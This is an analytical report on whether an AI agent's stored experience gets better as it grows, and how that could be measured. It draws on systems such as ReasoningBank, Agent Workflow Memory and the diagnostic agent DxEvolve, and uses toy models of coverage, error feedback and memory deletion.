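# Whether an AI agent's stored experience improves as it grows, and how to measure it

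## Stored experience and what it would mean for it to mature

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, using tools and feedback. It might click through a website or run commands in a code repository. Many agents keep a written store of experience from past tasks and consult it on later ones. The store can hold lessons, step-by-step routines, small programs or full records of past attempts. The agent's underlying language model, called its base model, usually keeps the same weights, so anything that carries over from one task to the next has to be in the store. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025, and publication accelerated sharply in 2025.

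An agent's store of experience grows almost by default, since every finished task is material for another entry, but the entries don't necessarily get better. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built DxEvolve, an agent that diagnoses patients from hospital records, and concluded that its stored experience becomes more actionable and more reusable with exposure, "rather than simply expanding in volume". Stored experience *matures* if the quality of its entries rises as it accumulates, and if the larger number of entries doesn't fully explain the rise, which is the harder condition to check.

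### The experience loop

The agent attempts a task and produces a *trajectory*, the full record of its observations, its actions and the outcome. A judge, which may be a test program, a person or a separate call to a language model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Next, a language model reads the trajectory and writes one or more *entries* from it, a step called *distillation*. The system adds these entries to the store. When a later task arrives, the system gives the agent some of the stored entries (*retrieval*), and the new attempt produces the next trajectory.

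Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, put the loop in symbols. They split the store into $M_k$, the raw records of everything before task $k$, and $S_k$, the rules, summaries and skills that a model has inferred from such records. For task $\tau_k$, a retrieval procedure $R$ searches both parts and returns material up to a limit $B$. The result, $C_k = R(\tau_k, M_k \cup S_k, B)$, is what the agent gets to read. The agent then produces a trajectory $e_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_k, C_k)$. The parameters $\theta$ of the base model never change. Afterwards the inferred part of the store becomes

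$$S_{k+1} = \mathcal{U}_k(S_k, \mathcal{A}_k; M_{k+1}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_k$ is the batch of newly written entries and $\mathcal{U}_k$ is the upkeep rule, which may simply append them or may filter, prune or merge. Since $C_k$ influences $e_k$, and $e_k$ is raw material for new entries, old entries can leave their mark on new ones.

Two systems for web-browsing agents implement these steps very differently. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents the first, a system of the same name designed to learn only from successes. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If the verdict is yes, a model extracts "workflows" from the trajectory, which are sub-routines of at least two steps that are likely to recur in other tasks. The model is instructed to replace particulars with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".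 Each workflow has a short description of its purpose and a series of steps, each recording the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The agent then sees every workflow collected so far when it attempts the next task. This is feasible because the experiments ran each website separately, which kept the collections small. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, the system reached a success rate of 35.5%, against 23.5% for the strongest earlier agent that used no human-written workflows.

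*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that learns from failures as well as successes. The base model judges its own attempt and then writes at most three entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The prompt instructs the model to explain why a successful attempt worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. In a blog post with the same title, Yan and Lee (2026) contrast a bare rule to click the "Load More" button with a lesson from a failure, which is to check the current page first to avoid getting caught in endless scrolling. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the two kinds of entry "workflows", which are structured sequences of actions, and "insights", which are separate rules and heuristics.

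ReasoningBank compares the text of a new task with that of every past task and copies the entries from the closest match into the agent's instructions. It adds new entries to the store but never merges, revises or deletes old ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the base model, the success rate on 684 WebArena tasks rose from 40.5% without a store to 48.8% with one. (A later re-test of both systems, with a stronger base model and repeated runs, found much less consistent gains.) On the shopping tasks alone, the success rate was 46.5% with entries from successes only and 49.7% when entries from failures were added.

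The judge's verdicts on those shopping tasks matched the truth only 72.7% of the time, so some entries in the store explain the success of an attempt that in fact failed. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, success rates were similar anywhere between 70% and 90% accuracy. This suggests that judging errors in that range have little effect on the score, but it is little evidence that the individual entries are correct.

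### Volume and quality

The volume of a store can be measured by its number of entries, its length in tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) or the number of tasks the agent has seen. These counts can change independently. ReasoningBank may store three hundred entries from a hundred tasks, while Agent Workflow Memory stores nothing after an attempt that its judge marks as failed. Merging ten entries into one reduces the number of entries but not the number of tasks the agent has seen.

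The amount of experience in the store also differs from the amount the agent reads. Ouyang and colleagues varied the number of past tasks whose entries the agent received. The success rate on the shopping tasks was 39.0% with none, 49.7% with one, and 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with two, three and four. Adding entries from more than one task lowered the success rate, though it stayed above the rate with none. An agent may also read an entry without acting on it, so this report distinguishes retrieval from *reuse*, which is an entry's actual influence on a later task.

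In the DxEvolve study, clinicians rated the quality of entries on correctness (including safety), generality and actionability. These criteria can be adapted to any agent. An entry is *reliable* if it is correct and safe to follow, *reusable* if it helps beyond the task it came from, and *actionable* if it specifies what to do and when.

Suppose someone asks an agent using a company's accounting website for the total spent with one supplier last year. The invoice list shows 25 rows per page, and the agent gives the wrong answer because it adds up only the first page. Here are two invented examples of entries a model might distil from this failure.

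> Poor version: Be careful with supplier totals. Harlow Paper came to 4,310 dollars last year.

> Good version: When a task asks for a total or a count over a list, look for page controls under the list before adding anything up. If there are several pages, go through all of them. Then compare the number of rows you added with the number of results the site displays.

The poor version contains the wrong total, so an agent that trusts it will repeat the error. It also covers only one supplier, and "be careful" is too vague to act on. The good version gives a trigger, an action and a check, and it applies to orders, search results or staff records as well as invoices.

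An entry can have some of these qualities and lack the rest. "Lists may run over several pages" is true and general, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, read entries that ReasoningBank had written and found repeated advice to use a website's API, its interface for programs. The advice was specific and would apply to many sites, but it was useless to these agents because they had only a browser. The same advice might have been good in another setting, so an entry's reliability depends partly on the environment where an agent follows it.

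Abstraction is a poor measure of the quality of stored experience. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, rank memory by level of abstraction, with raw trajectories at the bottom, corrected or annotated ones in the middle, and rules drawn from many trajectories at the top. Such rules are more likely to be reusable, but they can also be wrong in many more situations.

### Three routes to a better store

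The upkeep formula allows three kinds of improvement. First, new entries may start out better than earlier ones did, so that the batch $\mathcal{A}_k$ improves as $k$ grows, perhaps because the agent now has good advice in its context and produces cleaner trajectories to learn from. Second, the system may revise old entries in light of new trajectories, which is called *consolidation*. For example, the invoice lesson might have started as "look for more pages" and gained its row count after a second failure. Third, the system may select entries by keeping out weak candidates or removing harmful entries, which raises the average quality of the store without changing any individual entry.

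The published examples of maturing experience mostly concern the first route, even where the wording suggests the second. Ouyang and colleagues trace one ReasoningBank strategy, for finding information specific to a user, through four stages: looking for navigation links, re-checking identifiers, using search and filters to make sure nothing is missing, and cross-referencing the results with the task. They write that the strategy "matures", but ReasoningBank never rewrites an entry, so the stages are separate entries on one theme, and the early ones remain in the store. It is also a single example that they selected. Agent Workflow Memory has a similar example, in which a workflow for finding a place by its name became the opening of a longer one for getting the place's zip code. The longer workflow builds on experience, but it serves a different task, and nothing in the example shows that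 it is more reliable than the short one.

Revising stored experience can make it better or worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports stores that became less useful as a model kept rewriting them.

The case for selecting which records to keep looks stronger. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) followed an agent called AgentDriver over a long series of tasks. When new records had to pass a strict test, the agent at first lagged behind a version whose store held only correct records, then overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks. With no test, it fell further and further behind. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that selective retention matched or beat the best success rate of unrestricted growth with far fewer entries.

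Better new entries and better revisions both count as maturation. Selecting which entries to keep counts only in some cases. If the admission standard is fixed, the store has good entries from the start and gains more of them, so average quality is high but flat. A late rise in the score, like AgentDriver's, can then come from the growing number of good entries. If the system instead removes entries that have performed poorly in use, average quality rises with experience, and the store as a whole matures even though the agent writes no better entries than before.

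Each version of the claim needs its own comparison and leads to different advice. Testing whether the agent learns to write better lessons requires comparing early and late entries as they stood when written. Testing whether old lessons improve requires comparing earlier and later versions of the same entry. Testing selection by use requires comparing the surviving entries with a random sample of the same size from everything the agent wrote. If late entries are better when first written, it makes sense to replace early ones. If all the improvement comes from a fixed filter, writing many entries at once and filtering them strictly might give the same benefit. Pruning can also bias a comparison of early and late entries, because early entries have been through more rounds of it, so the survivors look better than early entries typically were.

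### Why a rising score is not enough

The obvious evidence for maturation is that the agent succeeds more often as its store grows. A small calculation shows how little that proves. Take 100 types of task, all equally common. Each entry helps with exactly one type, chosen at random, and every entry is as good as every other. *Coverage* is the share of task types for which the store holds a relevant entry. (Wang, Mao and colleagues use the same word for the share of steps in a trajectory that their workflows contain.) After $n$ entries the expected coverage is

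$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^n.$$

Suppose further that the agent succeeds on 40% of tasks without a relevant entry and on 60% with one.

| Entries | Coverage | Success rate | Gain from the last 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.0% | |
| 100 | 63% | 52.7% | 12.7 points |
| 200 | 87% | 57.3% | 4.6 points |
| 300 | 95% | 59.0% | 1.7 points |

The success rate rises by 19 points and then levels off, as a learning curve would, even though no stored entry is better than the first.

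Real curves have this shape. On WebArena's map tasks, the success rate of Agent Workflow Memory rose quickly over about the first 40 tasks and then settled. DxEvolve's accuracy also rises with the number of past patients, and the gains then taper off. Coverage may explain the first curve because WebArena's builders made many of its tasks by filling in shared templates, so one workflow may serve all the tasks from a template. To address this, Wang and colleagues ran the system on 197 tasks that each came from a different template. It succeeded on 33.2% of them, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without workflows. This is good evidence that the workflows are reusable across templates, but it doesn't show whether later workflows are better than earlier ones. Workflows of constant quality would give the same result if each helped with several templates.

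Adding entries can raise the score even after coverage is complete. Suppose half of all entries are sound and half are worthless, and this proportion stays the same as the store grows. A task type with one entry has a 50% chance of having a sound one. With three entries, the chance of having at least one sound entry is 87.5%. If retrieval tends to pick out the sound entry, the agent improves even though the average quality of entries stays the same.

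The flat end of a curve is also hard to interpret, because a curve can flatten even when late entries are as good as early ones. In the example with 100 task types, the 300th entry has only about a 5% chance of covering a type that the store lacks, so on average it adds a twentieth of what the equally good first entry added. The curve could flatten even if late entries were somewhat better than early ones, because most of them would be for task types that the store already covers.

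## Why later entries might be better, worse or no different

The same base model writes every entry in a store, working from the same instructions, so if later entries are better or worse than earlier ones, something else must have changed. The tasks may have changed, or the contents of the store, which the agent consults while producing the trajectories that later entries are based on.

### One loop, two directions

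Later entries might be better because earlier lessons change the agent's trajectory, which exposes it to new problems it can learn from. In the accounting website example, an agent with the lesson to look for more pages in its context goes through the whole list of invoices. It may then find that the total is still wrong because the list re-sorted itself between pages and one invoice appeared twice. The new lesson is to set a fixed sort order first. An agent that stopped at page one would never have met this problem.

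The same steps can carry an error forward. Suppose an early entry recommends the site's Export button as a quick way to get the whole list, but the button exports only the page on screen. The agent follows the advice and reports a wrong total. The export looks complete, so the judge accepts the answer, and the distilling model writes a new entry that recommends Export for any total or count. The bad advice now covers more tasks. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. It differs from reading the same bad entry twice because the model has written the error into a new entry.

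Improvement and decline both depend on how closely agents follow the records they retrieve. According to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, when a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the recorded output. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, so the agent may rely more on its entries as the store grows, whether they are right or wrong.

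Wang and colleagues split one turn of the harmful loop into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the trajectories behind a new entry include one from an agent with a flawed entry in its context. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the new entry is flawed, given that exposure, and $\eta$ the chance that the system then admits it to the store. The chance that one round of distillation adds a flawed entry with a flawed ancestor is

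$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.16. Decline isn't inevitable, because maintenance can reduce any of the factors: refusing to distil from exposed trajectories brings $q$ to zero, and a perfect filter does the same for $\eta$. Deleting the original flawed entry doesn't remove the trajectories it influenced or any entries the model has already written from them. A high $\alpha$ alone is weak evidence that exposure causes flawed entries. If the model writes flawed entries half the time without exposure, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 means that exposure made no difference.

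### Where the loop settles

An invented example shows how far this feedback can take a store. Suppose the agent reads one entry, chosen at random, before each task. If that entry is sound, the entry distilled afterwards is sound with probability 0.9. If it is flawed, or if the store is empty, the probability is 0.6. When a share $s$ of the store is sound, the chance that a new entry is sound is

$$0.9s + 0.6(1-s) = 0.6 + 0.3s.$$

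To keep the arithmetic simple, let each round of new entries replace the whole store.

| Round | Sound share, starting with no store | Sound share, starting with human-written entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Both columns approach $0.6/(1-0.3) \approx 0.86$, the only share that stays constant once reached. The agent and its habits are the same in both columns, but its experience would appear to improve if it started with no stored entries and to get worse if it started with expert ones.

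Most systems keep their old entries, so the share of sound entries in the store approaches 0.86 much more slowly. If nothing is ever deleted, the gap to 0.86 shrinks to about a fifth of its size each time the store grows tenfold. If 0.60 of the first 100 entries are sound, the share reaches about 0.81 at 1,000 entries and 0.85 at 10,000. New entries improve sooner. Their chance of being sound rises from 0.60 to 0.78 as soon as the agent has the first 100 entries to read, then to 0.84 at 1,000 entries and 0.85 at 10,000. Comparing the 200th entry with the 2,000th would therefore miss most of the improvement.

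Without the feedback term, every entry is sound with probability 0.6, no matter when the model writes it. This is the "no different" account, and it assumes only a fixed model and a fixed prompt. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) comes close to this account when it argues that the quality of distillation limits how well all methods of this kind can perform. Distillation also matters a great deal in the example, where raising the 0.6 to 0.65 raises the limit from 0.86 to 0.93.

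Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, built a similar model and estimated its parameters on an agent that turns questions into database queries. The store holds whole attempts, and the agent itself marks each one right or wrong. Let $p$ be the wrong share of the attempts marked right. The agent's error rate on new questions is $e = e_0 + \kappa p$, so it makes more mistakes as the store gets worse. If the agent accepts its wrong attempts with probability $\ell$ and its right ones with probability $r$, the wrong share of newly accepted attempts is

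$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,r}.$$

The estimates were $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $r = 0.90$. With these values, the model settles at a wrong share of 0.45, compared with an observed share of 0.42. Setting $\kappa$ to zero lowers the model's wrong share to 0.28, which Asadolahi and colleagues take as evidence that errors compound.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.28 comes from an error rate of 32%, the estimate for an agent whose retrieved attempts are all correct, and such an agent may be facing easier questions. The slope $\kappa$ stayed positive within each band of difficulty, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. The same experiment also included an agent with no memory, which got 47.6% of the questions wrong. Putting that rate into the formula, with no feedback, gives a wrong share of 0.43, which is at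 least as close to the observed figure as the feedback model's prediction.

### What the simple model leaves out

The recurrence does not include a filter on new entries. If a checker admitted 90% of sound entries and 30% of flawed ones, the store would settle at about 0.96, and the human-written store, which starts at 0.95, would improve slightly instead of declining.

This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, which may be false when both are language models. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this on a store of factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The correlation between its grades and the truth was 0.22. Correcting the grades with a larger model, GPT-5.4, raised the correlation only to 0.32, because the larger model tended to overrate the same wrong answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. A stronger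 checker may therefore improve a store less than a weaker one with access to different information.

Entries can also improve after they are stored. *Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate phone apps. Each entry is a sequence of actions for a small sub-task. The agent usually replays the stored sequence, but with a small probability it works out the sub-task from scratch. If the new attempt succeeds in fewer steps, the system overwrites the old entry. Under this rule, an entry can become shorter over time but never longer, though a shorter sequence isn't necessarily more reliable.

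An entry that was correct when the model wrote it can become wrong after a website is redesigned. A change in the mix of tasks seems less damaging. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* sorted the tasks of two agents into three clusters and presented the clusters one after another. With careful choices about which entries to add and delete, performance generally stayed close to its level with the tasks in their original order.

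The straight line in the formula is also an assumption. Suppose the agent reads three entries and sides with the majority, and the new entry is sound with probability 0.95 if the majority is sound and 0.05 if it isn't. The share of sound entries then climbs to 94% if it starts above half and falls to 6% if it starts below. Real agents probably don't follow their entries this strictly, but in any that nearly do, a few early accidents could leave two runs of the same agent with very different shares of sound entries.

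### The utility problem

A store can also lower performance when every entry in it is correct. Researchers met this in the 1980s in *explanation-based learning*, in which a program works out why a solution succeeded and generalises the explanation into a rule. One such program, PRODIGY/EBL, learned rules for choosing among options during a search. It had to check its rules at every step, and as the rules multiplied, the checking could take more time than the rules saved. This became known as the *utility problem*. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, gives the condition for avoiding it: the cumulative benefits of applying the knowledge must exceed the cumulative costs of testing whether it applies. For a single item, Minton's measure is

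$$\text{utility} = (\text{application frequency} \times \text{average savings}) - \text{match cost},$$

and the program deletes items whose utility is negative. An item's application frequency tends to fall as the store grows, because it has more competitors. Its measured utility can therefore drop although the item itself hasn't changed.

The more often a system searches its store, the sooner the work of searching outweighs the benefit. *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (Francis and Ram, 1994) compares rule learners with *case-based reasoning*, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar solved one, called a case, and adapting its solution. Suppose that learning cuts a search from 1,000 steps to 50 and each step takes one unit of computation, a saving of 950 units. A rule learner retrieves at each of the remaining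 50 steps, so it loses overall once a retrieval takes more than 19 units. A case-based system retrieves once per problem, so it loses overall only once a retrieval takes more than 950.

Agents like ReasoningBank resemble the case-based system in this respect. They search the store once per task, and comparing short texts takes little compute. Space in the agent's context is scarcer, and an added entry can displace a better one. For example, an agent that reads one entry per task might succeed on 80% of supplier totals with the right entry and on 30% with a misleading one. Its store at first holds only the right entry, then gains nine about totals on other websites, each correct for its own site. If retrieval now picks the right entry only half the time, success on supplier totals falls from 80% to 55%. *Hippo* (2026) reports an extreme case in which unchecked accumulation eventually reduced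 performance below that of an agent without memory.

### Competence and deletion

Deletion, which seems the natural remedy, can remove cases the system needs. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) distinguish a case-based system's performance, meaning its speed, from its *competence*, the range of problems it can solve. Deleting cases by Minton's measure protects speed but can discard a rarely used case that is the only way to solve some problem.

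Smyth and Keane define the *coverage* of a case as the set of problems it can solve, and the *reachability* of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list all future problems, so they treat the stored cases as a sample of them. For a case $c$ in a case base $C$,

$$\text{Coverage}(c) = \{c' \in C : \text{Adaptable}(c, c')\},$$
$$\text{Reachable}(c) = \{c' \in C : \text{Adaptable}(c', c)\},$$

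where $\text{Adaptable}(c, c')$ means that the system can adapt the solution of $c$ to solve $c'$. (Coverage here is a set of problems belonging to one case. The coverage of an agent's store, as used earlier, is a share of task types.) A case is *pivotal* if no other case can solve it, and *auxiliary* if a single other case covers everything it covers and more. Between these extremes are support cases, which come in groups with identical coverage, and spanning cases, which link areas that other cases cover separately. Smyth and Keane's rule, *footprint deletion*, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last.

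Smyth and Keane tested footprint deletion on a small system for valuing houses, which started with 50 cases and could solve all 160 test problems. The system then kept learning but could hold at most 75 cases. Its competence fell to 80% when it deleted cases by Minton's measure and to 86% when it deleted them at random, but stayed at 100% under footprint deletion. By their analysis, 27 of the original 50 cases were enough for full competence. Smyth and Keane acknowledge that the result depends on the stored cases resembling future problems.

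*Modelling the competence of case-bases* (Smyth and McKenna, 1998) shifts the focus from single cases to the competence of the whole collection. Its method divides a case base into groups of cases with overlapping coverage and estimates each group's contribution from its size and density. A tight cluster of near-duplicates therefore counts for less than the same number of well-spread cases.

An LLM agent loses less from a bad deletion than a pure case-based system does, since its base model can attempt any task unaided. The categories still matter for judging entries by age. An early entry may be pivotal only because it came first, and it stops being pivotal once a later entry handles the same tasks. Deleting either one then changes nothing, although deleting both would, so an entry may be good even if removing it has no effect.

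Agents can also delete records that led to poor results. One rule in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* removes a record after several retrievals if the tasks that used it went badly on average. For an agent that detects network intrusions, this rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the grader judging those tasks had the true answers. When a language model did the grading, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Selecting records by their results therefore improves a store only if the system can tell which results were good.

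### Predictions for early and late entries

The score can rise for a while under any of these accounts, because coverage grows under all of them. They predict different results when someone tests entries of different ages one at a time, each as the model first wrote it.

| Account | Late entries compared with early ones | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Improving loop | Better, with most of the gain near the start | The gain disappears if the agent works without the store while producing new trajectories |
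| Error-carrying loop | Worse, or wrong in the same ways | Errors outlast the deletion of the entry that introduced them |
| Constant distillation | The same | Changing the store doesn't change the quality of new entries |
| Crowding | The same | A well-chosen part of the store beats the whole |
| Selection by use | The same | Surviving entries beat a random sample of everything the model wrote |
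| Replacement | The same, if new entries start out no better | The current version of an old entry beats its first version |

Equal quality in early and late entries doesn't rule out feedback, because quality may have already levelled off. Comparing agents that start with different stores is a sharper test. If feedback is at work, agents that start with better entries should write better new ones, at least for a time. If distillation quality is constant, their new entries should be no better than those of agents that started with an empty store.

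## Early and late entries compared in a diagnostic agent

Ren and colleagues compared early and late entries in DxEvolve, their diagnostic agent. Two physicians rated a sample of each without knowing which was which, and the researchers used the agent's logs to measure how often it retrieved late entries. They conclude from these results and a learning curve that the agent's experience matures. DxEvolve writes one entry per case and, in these experiments, kept every entry as first written. Pruning therefore can't bias the comparison, and any difference between early and late entries was present when they were written.

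### The agent and its entries

DxEvolve diagnoses acute abdominal pain using real patients' records from MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of 2,400 anonymised cases from a Boston hospital. Every patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The agent starts with only the patient's history and must request the results of any physical examination, laboratory test or imaging. It can also search clinical guidelines, the PubMed index of medical papers and its own store. A case ends when the agent gives a diagnosis or reaches 20 steps.

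Under its instructions, the agent must search the store at least once before making a diagnosis. For each search, it writes a short description of the patient. The system converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a few entries with similar vectors. The agent may reword the description and search once more. The instructions also require it to ignore any advice that conflicts with the patient's own results.

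Each entry has three parts. The *experience pattern* describes the kind of patient the entry applies to, and the system uses it for matching. The *test-ordering experience* lists which tests to request, in what order, and when to order more. The *diagnostic decision experience* explains how to weigh the findings. One published entry comes from the case of a woman with cholecystitis whom the agent had misdiagnosed with a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue. Its pattern describes a young to middle-aged woman with right-sided pain, vomiting, chills and earlier abdominal operations, and it names both the correct diagnosis and the tempting wrong one. The test-ordering part recommends an examination, four laboratory tests and an ultrasound, with a CT scan only if the ultrasound is inconclusive and suspicion of a complication remains high. The decision part warns against assuming an obstruction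 just because the patient has had surgery.

The prompt for the model that writes these entries includes the true diagnosis, whether the agent got it right, automatic feedback on missing or unnecessary tests, and the tests that the patient's own clinicians ordered. The model may recommend only tests that the clinicians ordered, that appear in the feedback, or that the agent successfully requested. If the agent was wrong, the model is instructed to treat the agent's reasoning as a negative example and to base the entry on the ideal process that the feedback implies.

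ReasoningBank, by contrast, had only its own unreliable verdicts. Because DxEvolve has access to the right answers, its entries can't be based on a mistaken verdict. Even the early ones should therefore be fairly reliable, which leaves less room for late ones to be better. A positive result would apply to agents that also have the right answers, and might not carry over to agents that grade themselves.

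### A curve that flattens after 1,000 cases

Ren and colleagues reserved 400 cases for testing and used the other 2,000 to write entries. They put the 2,000 in a fixed order and built nested stores, with the store at size $k$ containing the entries from the first $k$ cases. Accuracy on the 400 held-out cases rose by an average of 8.97% over the first 1,000 source cases and by a further 0.9% over the next 1,000. Weaker base models stopped improving, while stronger ones kept improving slightly.

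Growing coverage could easily explain this curve. The benchmark has only four conditions, so the first 1,000 cases probably include most of the common ways these patients present. If the figures are percentage points, the gain from the second thousand cases is fewer than four patients out of 400. The nested design also prevents a direct comparison of early and late entries, because every larger store contains all the early ones. Testing the first 300 entries alone against the last 300 alone would be more informative, and a later section describes such a design.

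DxEvolve's results on patients from a Chinese hospital are good evidence that its entries are reusable. Ren and colleagues tested the agent on 293 patients, using only entries from the Boston cases. Fifty had a liver abscess or a urinary tract infection, conditions that none of the source cases had. On those conditions, DxEvolve was 17.1% more accurate than an earlier diagnostic agent. Some of that advantage comes from DxEvolve's workflow rather than its store. When the agent worked on the original Chinese records, its average gain was 11.9% over the earlier agent and 6.3% over a version of itself with no store. These tests used the store as a whole, so they can't show whether late entries transfer better than early ones.

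### Blinded ratings

For the rating study, Ren and colleagues drew 20 entries at random from cases 1–300 and 20 from cases 1700–2000. They removed the case number, the diagnosis label and the record of whether the agent had been right, then had the entries translated into Chinese. Two internal medicine physicians, with 15 and 8 years of experience, rated all 40 entries in random order for correctness, actionability and generality, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians didn't know the hypothesis or which period an entry came from.

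The mean rating was 4.17 out of 5 for early entries and 4.47 for late ones. Each entry received six ratings, so the difference is equivalent to one extra point on nearly two of them.

According to Ren and colleagues, late entries scored higher "across dimensions". However, the caption of the figure with the ratings defines a label for differences that are not significant, which implies that at least one comparison fell short. The text doesn't say which one, and it gives no p-values. With 20 entries in each group, a difference of 0.30 reaches the usual 5% threshold only if

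$$\frac{0.30}{s\sqrt{2/20}} > 2.02,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. That requires $s$ to be below about 0.47. Scores averaged over six ratings might well be that close together. Scores on a single scale average only two ratings, so they probably vary more, and a difference of the same size would be harder to establish.

The physicians agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for the average of the three scales. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between entries rather than disagreement between raters. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect one physician's taste. The scores may still not predict what helps the agent, since two experts can share a preference for advice that reads well.

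Early and late entries seem to differ more in how they present advice than in whether it is medically sound. Ren and colleagues write that both groups often contained reasonable guidance. Late entries more often gave it as clear conditional checks, with cues for when to order further tests, while early entries were more often specific to the original patient. This suggests that the entries improved more in how actionable and reusable they are than in how reliable they are.

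Blinded expert rating has an advantage over a learning curve because it scores one entry at a time, so the size of the store can't directly affect the result. Hiding the period also keeps raters from favouring late entries just because they are late. The sample is the weaker part of this study. All 40 entries come from two stretches of one fixed sequence, and Ren and colleagues don't say how they chose the order or whether the two stretches had the same mix of conditions. If late cases happened to include more of a condition that lends itself to simple general rules, late entries would score higher even without any maturation. Solving this would require entries from several runs, each with the cases in a different order, rather than more entries from the same two stretches.

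A rating also gives each entry a fixed score, although its usefulness depends on the task. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the usefulness of a memory $m$ for a later task $t$ as the change in reward that adding it causes. With $r$ for reward, that is

$$U(m,t) = r(t \text{ with } m) - r(t \text{ without } m),$$

where the rest of the context, the position of the memory and the random seed stay the same. Under this definition a memory has a profile of values across tasks and no single value. A physician who rates generality is in effect guessing the shape of that profile. For DxEvolve, researchers could check the guess by giving the agent one entry at a time on many patients.

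Usefulness also depends on the agent. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested published skills, which are packages of instructions and resources for agents, on 87 tasks. They used nine combinations of three language models and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The agents' trajectories showed that a recommended procedure could hinder an agent that struggled to carry it out or adapt it.

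*REM* (2026) reports a similar reversal in coding agents. With the stored experience held fixed, three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points from a document in the store, while the two strongest lost 2.0 to 9.1 points under every memory condition. The comparison across models used one run of each, so the individual figures are uncertain. DxEvolve's learning curves show the opposite pattern, with stronger models benefiting for longer. An expert's score for an entry can't capture either pattern, because the entry is the same whichever model uses it.

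Judging entries by their text can still be useful if the criterion is specific enough. Cheng and colleagues broke each task into the basic operations it required and ranked candidate skills by how well they supported those operations. The skill ranked first this way succeeded 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than the skill ranked first for relevance. A physician could similarly check whether a DxEvolve entry names the examination that would settle a given patient's diagnosis, instead of rating how actionable the entry is in general.

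### Late entries in the retrieval logs

The second piece of evidence for maturation comes from the logs of the 400 test cases. Ren and colleagues looked at how often the agent retrieved entries from the late stretch, both overall and in *error-correcting episodes*, cases that DxEvolve got right and the version without a store got wrong. The late share was 12.4% to 13.5% overall and 13.9% to 15.9% in error-correcting episodes. The increase was largest for the base model DeepSeek-V3.2. Ren and colleagues take this as confirmation that late entries have "superior functional utility".

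The late stretch holds about 300 of the 2,000 entries, or 15% of the store, which affects how to interpret the figures. If an entry's age made no difference to retrieval, late entries would make up about 15% of retrievals, and their share of retrievals divided by their share of the store would be close to 1.

| Test cases | Late entries' share of retrievals | Ratio to their share of the store |
|---|---|---|
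| All | 12.4–13.5% | 0.83–0.90 |
| Error-correcting episodes | 13.9–15.9% | 0.93–1.06 |

The agent retrieved late entries somewhat less often than expected from their number. In error-correcting episodes, it retrieved them more often, at about the expected rate.

These ratios assume that the percentages count individual entries. The figure's caption defines the measure as the fraction of "retrieval events" that involve late entries, and an event could also mean a whole search that returns several entries. In that case the expected figure is higher, because each returned entry is another chance to include a late one. For a search that returns three entries, it is

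$$1 - 0.85^3 \approx 39\%.$$

The paper says a search returns "a small set" of entries but gives no number. If each search returned three, an overall figure of 13% would mean that late entries turned up less than a third as often as expected from their number. Such a large shortfall would be strange, so the percentages more likely count individual entries. Neither interpretation shows the agent favouring late entries.

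Ren and colleagues describe measuring both stretches in the same way, but they don't report the early stretch's share of retrievals, so the most useful comparison can't be made. Late entries would have a clear advantage if early ones made up 9% of retrievals, with entries from the middle accounting for the rest, but early entries would have the advantage if their share were 18%. They also write in the discussion that the agent retrieved late entries for a wider range of patients, but they give no figures for either stretch.

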